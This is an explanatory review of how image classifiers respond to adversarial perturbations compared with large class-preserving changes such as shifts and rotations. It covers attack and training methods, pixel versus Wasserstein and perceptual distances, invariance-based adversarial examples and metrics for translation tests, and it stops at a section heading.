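# Stability of image classifiers to large changes within a class, compared with adversarial robustness

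## Two kinds of stability in an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Most are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of parameters that a training procedure adjusts to fit a set of labelled pictures. The usual measure of quality is accuracy on pictures kept out of training. Stability is a separate property that describes whether the predicted class stays the same when a picture changes but the thing it shows does not.

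A network can misclassify a photograph it previously classified correctly if a faint pattern is added to the whole picture, or if the picture is shifted sideways or up and down. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) added such a pattern to a photograph and tested it on GoogLeNet, a network of that period. The pattern changed each pixel value by 0.007 on the network's input scale, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The difference was invisible, but the predicted class changed. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) shifted photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, by up to 24 pixels in each direction, roughly a tenth of the image size. For about 15% of the test photographs, at least one of the shifts tried turned a correct prediction into a wrong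 one. Vision transformers, a later family of networks, have the same weakness. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) compared several of them under the most damaging small shift of the camera frame, and the plain transformer lost the most accuracy.

### Pixels, scores and true labels

An image classifier takes a picture as a list *x* of *d* numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled between 0 and 1. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, *d* = 3,072. The classifier is a function *f* that turns *x* into one score per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score.

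The loss *L*(*x*, *y*) measures how badly those scores fit a label *y*. The usual choice, cross-entropy, converts the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of *y*. It is close to zero when *y* has nearly all the probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training changes the network's parameters to reduce the average loss. The input gradient, ∇ₓ*L*, measures how the loss changes with the pixels when the parameters are fixed. It is a list of *d* slopes, one per pixel value, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

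Two norms measure the size of a change *δ*. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. If each of the 3,072 values changes by 0.01, the L-infinity norm is 0.01 and the L2 norm is about 0.55. If only one value changes, by 0.55, the L2 norm is about the same but the L-infinity norm is 55 times larger. All the images within a distance *ε* of *x* form a ball of radius *ε* around it.

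The last ingredient is the true labeller *g*, which gives the correct class of any image. Nobody can write *g* down, so people looking at the images stand in for it. *Wasserstein Diffusion Tikhonov Regularization* (Lin, Dukler and colleagues, 2019) proposes a training penalty meant to help with both faint patterns and large changes. It defines an attack as successful when the classifier agrees with *g* on the original image but disagrees with *g* on the altered one. A changed prediction is not necessarily an error, since a picture of a 3 redrawn as a 5 should change class.

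### What each definition demands

A classifier *g* is stable to adversarial perturbations at an image *x* if it predicts the same class for *x* + *δ* as for *x*, for every *δ* whose norm is at most *ε*. An adversarial perturbation is a *δ* within this bound that changes the predicted class. The usual summary measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still classifies correctly under the strongest perturbation an attack can find.

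A classifier is stable to in-class variation if it assigns the right class to every altered image *x′* with *g*(*x′*) = *g*(*x*), however many pixels have changed and by however much. Read strictly, this requirement includes most of adversarial robustness, because adding a faint pattern to an image does not change its true class either. No test can cover every image in a class, so researchers pick a family of changes that plainly keep the class, such as shifts, turns, a new viewpoint or different light. The resulting images usually overlap very little with the small ball around *x* used to define adversarial robustness.

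Suppose a 32 by 32 colour image is white on the left and black on the right. Sliding it by one pixel flips a single column between black and white. The L-infinity distance between the two images is 1, the largest possible and about 32 times the bound of 8/255 that researchers commonly set for images of this size. The L2 distance is the square root of 96, or about 9.8, compared with a common bound of 0.5. Photographs have softer edges, but Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) note in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that for most images a one-pixel translation is a large change in any such norm, though a person would find it subtle.

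The sets of allowed changes also have different shapes. A small ball allows tiny changes in all 3,072 directions at once. Shifts and turns have only three adjustable numbers (across, down and angle), but each can vary widely. Engstrom and colleagues could therefore cover nearly the whole range of shifts and turns by trying 775 combinations per image, whereas no grid could cover the ball. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish changes that a viewer cannot detect from changes that only preserve the content, and they think the second kind describes real attackers better. For example, someone who illegally streams a boxing match can get past a copyright filter by cropping the video or filming it off a television screen, because the audience will accept the visible changes. Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real system whose attacker would need an undetectable change and found no compelling case.

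For shifts and turns, both the worst and the typical case are informative, whereas inside a small ball only the worst case is of much interest, because a random pattern of the same size has effects on the class scores that mostly cancel. Engstrom and colleagues tested a standard network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where it scored 92.6% on unaltered images. Under random shifts of up to 3 pixels it scored 88.5%, and under the worst shift for each image 66.2%. When they added turns of up to 30 degrees, the random figure fell to 60.9% and the worst-case figure to 2.8%. A camera in ordinary use produces random changes, so a low score on them is a problem even where no attacker exists. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) applied a fixed shift of one pixel rather than searching for a bad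 one, and under some ways of preparing the image the top prediction changed up to about 30% of the time.

### How an attack finds the worst case

Since nobody can check every point in a ball, attacks climb the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step:

*x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*))

Each pixel value moves by exactly *ε*, up or down, whichever raises the loss. In a linear model, these small changes add up. If the score is a weighted sum of *n* inputs and the weights have average size *m*, then moving every input by *ε* in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by *εmn*. This effect grows with *n*, while the L-infinity norm of the change stays at *ε*, and images have thousands of inputs or more. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the fragility of neural networks mainly to their near-linear behaviour.

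One long step overshoots when the loss surface bends. The iterative version (I-FGSM), which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, takes many short steps, recomputes the gradient each time, and clips every pixel to within *ε* of its original value. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the general form of this procedure, steps uphill on the loss surface and then returns to the nearest point in the allowed set. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from random points in the ball. They ran 100,000 restarts for five images from each of two datasets, and the final losses were close together. They took this as evidence that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

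That confidence in PGD was somewhat too high. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed how PGD can miss adversarial perturbations that exist. When a network gives almost all the probability to the right class, cross-entropy is so flat that its gradient rounds to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. On one published CIFAR-10 network, this happened at nearly every pixel. Dividing all the class scores by a constant does not change the predictions, but it gave PGD a usable gradient and revealed a much lower robust accuracy.

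Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. FAB searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted class. Square Attack uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and found a lower robust accuracy than the published one in all but two cases. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. The robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack is still an upper bound on the true value, because a stronger attack might succeed where these four fail.

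These attacks can also be used to defend a network. In adversarial training, each step first perturbs the images to raise the current network's loss and then adjusts the network to lower its loss on the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues write this as a min-max problem, in which the chosen parameters minimise the average, over the data, of the largest loss that any allowed *δ* can cause. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images of handwritten digits, and the error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with PGD and reached 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack has since risen greatly, with some loss of accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The most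 robust CIFAR-10 model, at an L-infinity bound of 8/255, classifies 75.28% of images correctly under attack and 93.6% without one, compared with 99.5% on clean images for the best ordinary model.

### Why the balls are small

Adversarial training constantly produces new images that need labels, and people cannot label every one. Goodfellow and colleagues described using a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points" instead. Copying is safe only if the true class has not changed. Lin and colleagues call very small perturbations the obvious and most common way to ensure this when nothing else is known about *g*.

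The definition of an adversarial example narrowed in the same way. Broadly, it covers any input built to make the classifier disagree with *g*. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain that this definition was hard to work with because it depends on *g*, so researchers studied small norm-bounded changes instead, assuming that these keep the label. That assumption can fail at bounds researchers use, but it made experiments easier to run and compare. Norm bounds were also convenient computationally, because one simple formula returns a point to an L2 or L-infinity ball.

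By 2018 Gilmer and colleagues had listed more than fifty papers on defences that followed essentially these rules. Engstrom and colleagues point out that images can look alike without being close in pixel norm, although images that are close enough do look alike. A rule that allows only changes of small norm therefore excludes nearly every shift, rotation and change of lighting. The formula of Mądry and colleagues works with any set of allowed changes, but they chose the L-infinity ball as a stand-in for visual similarity and named richer notions of similarity as a direction for later work.

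### In-class variation and distribution shift

Distribution shift means that images occur with different frequencies in use than in the classifier's training data. In-class variation depends on whether images share a label, regardless of how common they are. An upside-down chair is still a chair, so a photograph of one is an in-class variation whether the training set held thousands like it or none.

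Researchers don't always keep this distinction clear. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) counts rotations and added noise as synthetic distribution shifts. That is reasonable if the training images were all upright and clean, but a rotated test image is not a shift for a network trained on randomly rotated images. By contrast, *OOD-CV-v2* (2023) deliberately uses test images whose object shape, pose, texture, surroundings or weather fall outside the training set. Convolutional networks (the older standard design, which slides small filters across the image) and transformers lost similar amounts of accuracy on these images.

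An experiment by Azulay and Weiss shows how both kinds of stability can affect a single result. They scored each test image for how closely it resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set, then shifted it by one pixel. The prediction almost never changed for the most typical images, but it changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical, even though the same cropping procedure had supplied shifted copies during training. The networks had become stable only to shifts of familiar-looking pictures, so part of the instability measured in a shift test is due to how unfamiliar the picture is rather than to the shift.

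Unfamiliarity cannot be the whole explanation, though. *In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search* (2021) describes an experiment with computer-rendered objects in which the camera and lighting settings for training and test images came from the same uniform distribution. Both convolutional networks and transformers still misclassified many test images, and even subtle changes in perspective or lighting could cause errors.

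## Why pixel distance is a poor guide to class

A ball around an image represents the image's class well if it contains all the images in that class and no others, but ordinary pictures violate both conditions.

### Moving an edge and moving a dot

For a 32 by 32 colour image, the longest L2 change inside the usual L-infinity ball moves all 3,072 values by 8/255, and its length is (8/255) × √3072, or about 1.74. If the contrast in the earlier black-and-white picture with a vertical edge is reduced to 0.5 in every colour channel, moving the edge sideways by 4 pixels changes 384 values (4 columns × 32 pixels × 3 channels) by 0.5 each. The L2 length of this change is √(384 × 0.25), or about 9.8, more than five times the longest change in the ball. Moving the edge by a single pixel gives a length of 4.9, which is also outside the ball. The shifted picture would fall inside the ball only if the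 contrast of the edge were 8/255 or less, which is close to invisible.

A slight shift and rotation can also produce a large pixel distance in real photographs. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives the distances for two small photographs, of a dog and a horse, that a network misclassified after such a change. In both cases at least 3,010 of the 3,072 pixel values changed, and the L2 distance was at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43.

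A small norm also doesn't guarantee that two images look alike. Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online to label images, some of which they had altered to mislead both people and networks. In one study, they limited the L0 norm, which counts the changed pixels. When they changed about 4% of the pixels in a handwritten digit, people named the original digit only 3% of the time.

In a second example, a black image has one pixel of brightness 1, and this bright dot moves to the right. The old position loses 1 and the new position gains 1, so the L2 distance from the original image is √2 whether the dot moves one place or crosses the whole picture. This happens because L2 and L-infinity compare each pixel only with the pixel in the same position, and do not depend on which positions are neighbours. Scrambling the pixels of two photographs in the same way, until neither is recognisable,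 would therefore leave both distances between them unchanged.

### Counting the movement of brightness

The Wasserstein distance depends on how far brightness has to travel to turn one image into the other. Treat a grey image as an amount of brightness at each pixel, scaled so that the total is 1. A transport plan Π from image *x* to image *y* lists, for every pair of pixels *a* and *b*, the amount Π(*a*, *b*) that goes from *a* to *b*. No amount is negative. The amounts leaving *a* must add up to *x*(*a*), and the amounts arriving at *b* must add up to *y*(*b*). If *d*(*a*, *b*) is the distance between the two pixels on the image grid, the Wasserstein-2 distance is the square root of the cost of the cheapest plan:

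*W*₂(*x*, *y*) = min over Π of √( Σ Π(*a*, *b*) · *d*(*a*, *b*)² )

This is the version that Lin and colleagues use. Leaving out the square and the root gives the Wasserstein-1 distance, or earth mover's distance.

For the single dot only one plan exists, which sends all the brightness *k* places, so the Wasserstein-2 distance is *k*. The same holds for any bright shape on a black background that slides by *k* pixels, provided nothing leaves the frame. Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with handwritten digits, showing images that lie a fixed distance from one digit on the way to others. On a straight line in L2, one digit fades out while the other fades in, whereas on the Wasserstein path the strokes themselves move. They hope that larger changes will stay within the class under the Wasserstein distance, which is also why they build a gradient norm from it.

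The Wasserstein distance captures little besides movement within the picture plane. If a lamp dims evenly, scaling the total brightness back to 1 removes the change. If the lamp instead moves from the left of the scene to the right, and a tenth of the brightness has to travel 16 pixels across the image, the distance is √(0.1 × 16²), or about 5.1. Sliding the whole picture by five pixels would give about the same distance, yet the objects lit by the lamp have not moved. If a hand covers a bright cup, the transport plan has to move the lost brightness elsewhere in the image. An object that turns in depth reveals surfaces whose brightness was nowhere in the first image. An optimal plan still exists in these cases, but it no longer describes what happened in the scene.

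Even when a digit only moves, the distance depends on which parts of the image are bright. Sliding a white digit on a black page by *k* pixels gives a distance of *k*. The same slide gives a much smaller distance for a black digit on a white page, because most of the brightness is in the page, which doesn't move.

### When a distance and a class disagree

Tramèr and colleagues turned the mismatch between distance and class into a definition. They call the true labeller *g* an oracle, and they let it answer "no class" for an image that nobody could label. A distance is aligned with *g* if every image is closer to all the members of its own class than to any member of another class:

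dist(*x*, *x*₁) < dist(*x*, *x*₂) whenever *g*(*x*₁) = *g*(*x*) and *g*(*x*₂) ≠ *g*(*x*)

A single exception makes the distance misaligned. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives one for L2 from MNIST, a collection of grey 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. A 4 and a 9 are 2.83 apart, while a 4 and a copy of it with random noise are 4.8 apart. Goodfellow therefore prefers L-infinity, in which the noise measures only 0.3 and the closest two digits of different classes that he found, excluding the 1s, are 0.76 apart. But L-infinity fails on movement, because sliding a sharp white stroke by one pixel produces a distance of 1.

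The next ingredient is the size of the smallest class-changing perturbation at *x*:

*ε*\*(*x*) = the smallest ‖*δ*‖ for which *g*(*x* + *δ*) is a class other than *g*(*x*)

If the distance is misaligned at *x*, an image *x*₂ of another class lies at distance *ε*\*(*x*), and an image *x*₁ of the same class lies farther away. Suppose we train a classifier to give the same answer throughout a ball of radius *ε* around *x*. If *ε* is smaller than *ε*\*(*x*), the ball excludes *x*₁, so even a classifier that is robust inside the ball may be too sensitive and misclassify *x*₁. If *ε* is larger, the ball contains *x*₂, and a classifier that is constant on the ball is too invariant because it gives *x*₂ the class of *x*. This makes *x*₂ an invariance-based adversarial example, a changed image whose true class is different but whose predicted class is the same.

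A large ball makes an error unavoidable, while a small ball only leaves one possible. With a small ball, a network may still classify *x*₁ correctly for some other reason, such as training on shifted copies. Setting each image's radius just below its own *ε*\*(*x*) would avoid the forced errors, but *x*₁ would still lie outside the ball.

Pixel distance could be replaced with a better distance, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a fully aligned one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With an aligned distance, a perfect classifier needs only one labelled example of each class. Any new image is closer to the example of its own class than to all the others, so copying the label of the nearest example is always right. Conversely, a perfect classifier is enough to define an aligned distance, which is 0 between two images it assigns to the same class and 1 otherwise.

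The Wasserstein distance cannot pass this test. It depends only on brightness and pixel positions, and it should not be expected to recognize all handwriting by comparison with ten stored digits. As a hypothetical example, suppose that closing the top of a 4 to make a 9 moves a tenth of the ink by five pixels. The Wasserstein-2 distance is √(0.1 × 5²), or about 1.6. Sliding the 4 sideways by two pixels gives a distance of 2, so the 9 is closer to the original 4 than the shifted 4 is.

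But the lemma covers only perfect alignment and doesn't settle how much a partly aligned distance can help. In L2, sliding a vertical white stroke 20 pixels tall by one pixel changes 40 values by 1, a distance of √40, or about 6.3. That is more than twice the distance between Goodfellow's 4 and 9, so an L2 ball small enough to exclude that 9 also excludes this slide. In the made-up Wasserstein case, a ball of radius 1.5 excludes the 9 and includes every slide of up to a pixel and a half. This kind of gain is enough for Lin and colleagues, who argue only that larger changes are "more likely" to stay within the class. How much in-class variation fits below *ε*\*(*x*) has to be measured, and it will differ between a slide and a change of lighting.

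### Digits that change class inside the ball

Researchers can also measure whether balls of the sizes they use contain images of other classes. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only vision task on which networks had become robust within large balls, with L-infinity bounds of 0.3 or 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Goodfellow's closest pair of digits, which are 0.76 apart, suggests that 0.4 is too large. An image halfway between them is 0.38 from each, so no classifier can be stable at 0.4 around both and still tell them apart.

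The automated method starts from a test digit and takes training digits of other classes as possible targets. It rotates each by up to 20 degrees, shifts it by up to 6 pixels, slants it by up to 20% and resizes it by up to 50%, then keeps the version closest to the test digit as the target. For the L-infinity norm, it blends the test digit toward the target as far as the bound allows. For the L0 norm, it groups the differing pixels into clusters and tries every combination of clusters. It then uses an image generator trained on digits to pick the result that looks most like the new class, and this step halves the number of changed pixels on average. The successful L0 examples changed about 26 of 784 pixels. One author also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the bound.

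Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with an equal number of untouched digits. An example counted as a success if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label. Out of 100 digits, the automated method succeeded on 55 under L0, 21 at an L-infinity bound of 0.3, and 37 at a bound of 0.4. The hand-made examples succeeded 88% of the time at 0.4, so the automated figures understate how often a digit's class can be changed within the bound.

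The clearest evidence comes from a network with a certified defence, which is a mathematical proof covering every perturbation within a set bound. The proof guaranteed that the network would give the original test label on at least 87% of the test digits for any change within a bound of 0.4. The network agreed with people's labels on 60% of the automated examples according to the paper's introduction, or 63% according to its detailed results, and on 12% of the hand-made ones. A network that never changed its answer would get almost exactly these scores, because people had changed their label on 37% of the first set and 88% of the second. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the wrong answer wherever the true class had changed.

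Undefended networks were also too invariant, though less so than adversarially trained ones. On the 21 successful examples at 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people a third of the time, and a network adversarially trained at that bound never did. This is a small sample, but the ordering was similar on the L0 examples, where the undefended network agreed with people 80% of the time and a network adversarially trained on L2 perturbations did so 27% of the time.

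Training with a smaller perturbation ball helps less than one would expect, because excess invariance extends beyond the training bound. Networks trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on class-changing examples at 0.3 and above. Ordinary robustness does not extend in this way. A network trained at 0.3 had 92% robust accuracy at 0.3 but only 7% at 0.4.

Such networks still score well on ordinary test digits, and Tramèr and colleagues explain why with a small model. In it, the true class is the sign of one feature, *x*₁, whose value is +½ or −½. A second feature, *x*₂, is +1 or −1 and has little to do with the class in general. But collecting and cleaning a dataset removes unusual cases, so *x*₂ nearly always matches the class in the cleaned data. A classifier that uses only the sign of *x*₂ then has high test accuracy, and it withstands any change of up to 0.99 per feature. An attacker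 can still flip the true class by moving *x*₁ a little more than ½, without changing the classifier's output. MNIST has such features too. For example, the number of pixels brighter than one half should be a poor predictor of whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is a fairly good one.

If unused variation in the data is the cause, adding variation should help, and it did to some extent. Networks agreed with people more often on the class-changing examples when the researchers rotated and shifted the training digits before perturbing them. With large perturbation bounds, these networks still did worse than an undefended network.

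### Invariance without a bound

Before this experiment, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) had defined invariance-based adversarial examples in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, with no limit on the size of the change. They built a network that also runs backwards, so that each image corresponds to exactly one list of final values. For ImageNet, the first 1,000 values are the class scores, and the classifier does not use the rest. They combined the scores from one photograph with the unused values from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same class scores as the first.

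The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of VGG19, a standard network of the time, so the effect wasn't due to a poor classifier. A gradient search produced nearly the same effect on ResNet-152, an ordinary network that can't be run backwards. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem to the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for extracting enough evidence to predict the label but not for using the remaining evidence. Their remedy adds a second classifier that learns to predict the class from the ignored values, while the main network learns to keep class information out of those values.

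Tramèr and colleagues added a bound because without one, any ordinary 3 that a network mistakes for an 8 would count as a changed version of some 8, which can make the attack trivial. They also point to research with an apparently opposite result, in which adversarial training made it harder to find two images of different classes with nearly equal scores. The findings are compatible because a network can keep the same top class throughout a ball while its scores vary. Adversarial training may therefore reduce the invariance that Jacobsen and colleagues found in the scores while increasing the invariance of the final decision inside the ball.

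### Replies, and the bound used for photographs

The problem also appears in colour photographs, although the bound commonly used for them, 8/255, is about a tenth of the MNIST bounds. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran AutoAttack at 8/255 against their most robust CIFAR-10 network, which got 2,629 of the 10,000 test images wrong. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled these images, and by the paper's criterion 727 of them no longer showed their original class. In 39% of those 727, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. The researchers estimate that people would label about 90% of the attacked test set correctly, assuming they made no mistakes on the images the network got right.

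Only three colleagues judged the images, which were the hardest in the set. Even so, their result means that the best CIFAR-10 model's leaderboard score should be compared with a figure nearer 90% than 100%. A network that reached 100% would be wrong about what some of the pictures show. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the test, which raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

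Another response is to train on class-changing images as well. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tried this on MNIST in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. They tested on 100 images with adversarial perturbations of size 0.3 and 100 of the hand-made class-changing digits from the 2020 experiment. An undefended network scored 0% on the first set and 80% on the second. A network with adversarial training alone scored 88.9% and 57.9%. Training on both kinds of image gave 79% and 71%, which is a better balance but still below the undefended network on the class-changing digits.

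Labeling was the difficult part, because the automated method's labels were often wrong. When Rauter and colleagues retrained the undefended network on 500 examples with those labels, its accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%. They had to ask ten people to label the examples instead, so the method loses the main convenience of a norm ball, which is that its examples need no new labels.

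In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and Sriramanan (2022) allow each pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image to change by up to 16/255. Some changes within this limit alter what a person sees, and others do not. Their training method tries to make the network's prediction match a person's in both cases. It outperformed earlier defences at 16/255 and also at 8/255, which suggests that part of the conflict comes from giving every altered image within the limit its original label.

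### Distances learned from vision

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) bounds perturbations with LPIPS instead of a pixel norm. LPIPS compares the activations that two images produce in a trained network, using weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. The paper describes this as an approximation, because nobody can compute the true perceptual distance efficiently.

LPIPS also has adversarial examples. *E-LPIPS* (2019) set a bound equal to the LPIPS distance between an image and a slightly noisy copy, and moved the image towards an unrelated picture. The results stayed within the bound but looked clearly different to people. Other, barely visible changes greatly increased the LPIPS distance. An LPIPS ball, like a pixel ball, can therefore include images that look different and exclude images that look almost the same.

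Adversarial training can partly protect learned image distances from attack. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this on NIGHTS, a dataset in which people chose which of two images was more like a third. A distance based on DINO, a network that learned from unlabelled images, matched people's choices 90.2% of the time, but only 1.1% under an attack bounded by 4/255. Adversarial training raised agreement under attack to 72.2% without reducing it on clean images, where it was 90.9%.

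*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) builds a distance from the inner layers of such robust networks and uses it to search for a short path from an image to one that a classifier puts in another class. Such a search tends to end in adversarial noise when it uses pixel distance, but the paper reports visible and meaningful changes with the new distance. It concludes that a good enough distance can separate meaningful changes from adversarial noise. However, the networks behind these distances were trained to be robust within a pixel ball, so the choice of ball still influences the distances.

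Newer distances also match human judgement far better than pixel error does. In *JLD*, Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026) compared pairs of damaged images with equal pixel error. Pixel error picked the image people preferred 51.1% of the time, which is close to chance. Their distance, which weights the early features of a vision network by how strongly its output responds to them, picked it 79.9% of the time. In *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026), people judged whether a generated scene was the same as an original, and pixel similarity had no effect on their answers. *A new Image Similarity Metric* (2026) combines an earth mover's distance between textures with a measure of colour difference, and reports its clearest advantage on images with distorted shapes.

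All of these distances are meant to measure how alike two images look, not whether they show the same class. The JLD distance compares two aligned images patch by patch, so it suits compression damage better than a shifted camera. NIGHTS deliberately includes differences in pose, perspective and the number of objects, so a distance that matches people's choices there should place a chair some way from the same chair turned around. To follow class, it would have to place the turned chair closer to the original chair than a stool photographed from the original angle is.

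## Measuring stability to shifts and rotations

No known measure of distance between images corresponds exactly to class, so tests of within-class variation usually don't use one. Instead, the tester chooses a family of changes that preserve the class and applies them to labelled images. Shifts and rotations within the image plane are the easiest to test, because a short program can apply them to any photograph.

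### The steps of a test

The tester begins by choosing a range. It has to be narrow enough that the true class survives every change in it, since a 6 turned by 180 degrees is a 9. Engstrom and colleagues allowed turns of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size in each direction. If (0, 0) is the centre of the image, a turn by *θ* followed by a shift of (*a*, *b*) moves the pixel at (*u*, *v*) to (*u′*, *v′*), where

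*u′* = *u* cos *θ* − *v* sin *θ* + *a*

*v′* = *u* sin *θ* + *v* cos *θ* + *b*

These positions are rarely whole numbers, so the program has to estimate the brightness between the original pixels. Bilinear interpolation, a common method, averages the four nearest pixels, weighted toward the closer ones. Shifting or rotating the image also leaves part of the frame empty. The tester can fill the gap with black, a mirror image of the nearby content, or the pixels that slid out on the opposite side (wrap-around). If the photograph is larger than the network's input, the tester can instead use the part of the photograph just outside the frame.

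The network then classifies every version, and the tester reduces the answers to a summary measure.

### Flips, consistency and accuracy

The label flip count is the number of times the predicted class changes between neighbouring images in an ordered sequence, such as a picture shifted one pixel further at each step. Shift consistency is the share of images whose predicted class stays the same after a random translation. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) compares the shifted image with the original, while *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) compares two random shifts of the same image. Neither measure uses the true label.

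Accuracy on a random transformation is the share of test images the network classifies correctly when each is randomly altered once. Worst-of-*k* accuracy draws *k* random versions of each image and counts the image as correct only if the network gets the worst of them right. It equals accuracy on a random transformation when *k* = 1 and falls as *k* grows. Grid accuracy requires the right answer at every setting in a fixed grid. Even a fine grid can give too high a figure, because the network may fail at a setting between two grid points.

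Suppose we have a photograph of a cat and ten copies, each shifted one pixel further to the right than the last. One classifier labels the first five images "cat", the sixth "dog" and the last five "cat". Another labels the first five "cat" and the last six "dog". A constant classifier labels any image "dog".

| Measure | One "dog" in the middle | Switches to "dog" | Always "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
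| Label flip count | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct versions | 10 of 11 | 5 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Shifted copies that get the same answer as the original | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chance that three different versions, picked at random, are all correct | 73% | 6% | 0% |
| Correct at every setting | no | no | no |

The classifier that switches to "dog" for good has a better flip count than the one that mislabels a single version, although it gets half as many versions right. The constant classifier has a perfect flip count and perfect consistency but is useless. Reports therefore need to give accuracy alongside flip counts. This matters for the translation test of Lin and colleagues, whose result is a flip count. Grid accuracy has a different weakness, because it treats getting one of the eleven versions wrong the same as getting all eleven wrong.

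Real networks can also be stable without being accurate. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, changed how a network downsamples its grid of positions between layers. Their networks had 100% shift consistency even before training, when the parameters were random and the answers were no better than guesses.

Something similar may explain an odd result in Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*. They shifted CIFAR-10 images by up to 3 pixels and rotated them by up to 10 degrees, using only images that an ordinary network had classified correctly. On average, 88.4% of the altered versions fooled the network, but for every picture of a bird the rate was below 20%. They concluded that the network had learned features of birds that hardly change under these transformations. But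 a network that classified almost every altered picture as a bird would produce the same pattern, because nine in ten of the test images show something else. The average is also hard to reconcile with the results of Engstrom and colleagues, whose standard network still classified 88.54% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after random shifts of up to 3 pixels, whereas shifts alone fooled Dumont and colleagues' network 88.8% of the time.

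### Results on three datasets

Engstrom and colleagues tested networks from 2017, but few studies compare so many training methods under one test. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST, a deeper one for CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, for ImageNet. The grid combined five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 rotation angles. Black pixels filled the gaps this left in the images. The table gives accuracy in percent on clean images, on one random transformation per image, and on the grid.

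| Training | MNIST clean | MNIST random | MNIST grid | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 random | CIFAR-10 grid | ImageNet clean | ImageNet random | ImageNet grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.31 | 94.23 | 26.02 | 92.62 | 60.93 | 2.80 | 75.96 | 63.39 | 31.42 |
| Without random crops | – | – | – | 90.34 | 54.64 | 1.86 | 70.81 | 59.09 | 16.52 |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 98.65 | 88.02 | 1.20 | 80.21 | 58.33 | 6.02 | – | – | – |
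| Random shifts and turns | 99.53 | 99.35 | 95.79 | 90.02 | 90.92 | 58.90 | 65.96 | 68.60 | 32.90 |
| Random, wider range | 99.34 | 99.31 | 96.95 | 88.83 | 91.18 | 61.69 | 66.19 | 67.58 | 33.86 |
| Worst-of-10 | 99.48 | 99.37 | 97.32 | 91.34 | 92.35 | 69.17 | 76.14 | 73.19 | 52.76 |
| Worst-of-10, wider range | 99.42 | 99.39 | 97.88 | 91.00 | 92.11 | 71.15 | 74.64 | 71.36 | 50.23 |

The standard CIFAR-10 network does far better on random transformations than on the grid because, for most images, only a small share of the settings cause an error. But it misclassifies a sizeable minority of images at 20% or more of the settings. The angles that cause errors form several separate bands. A network may misclassify an image rotated by 8 degrees but classify it correctly at 15, so a test that tries only the largest rotation can miss the error.

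### Why gradient search misses the failures

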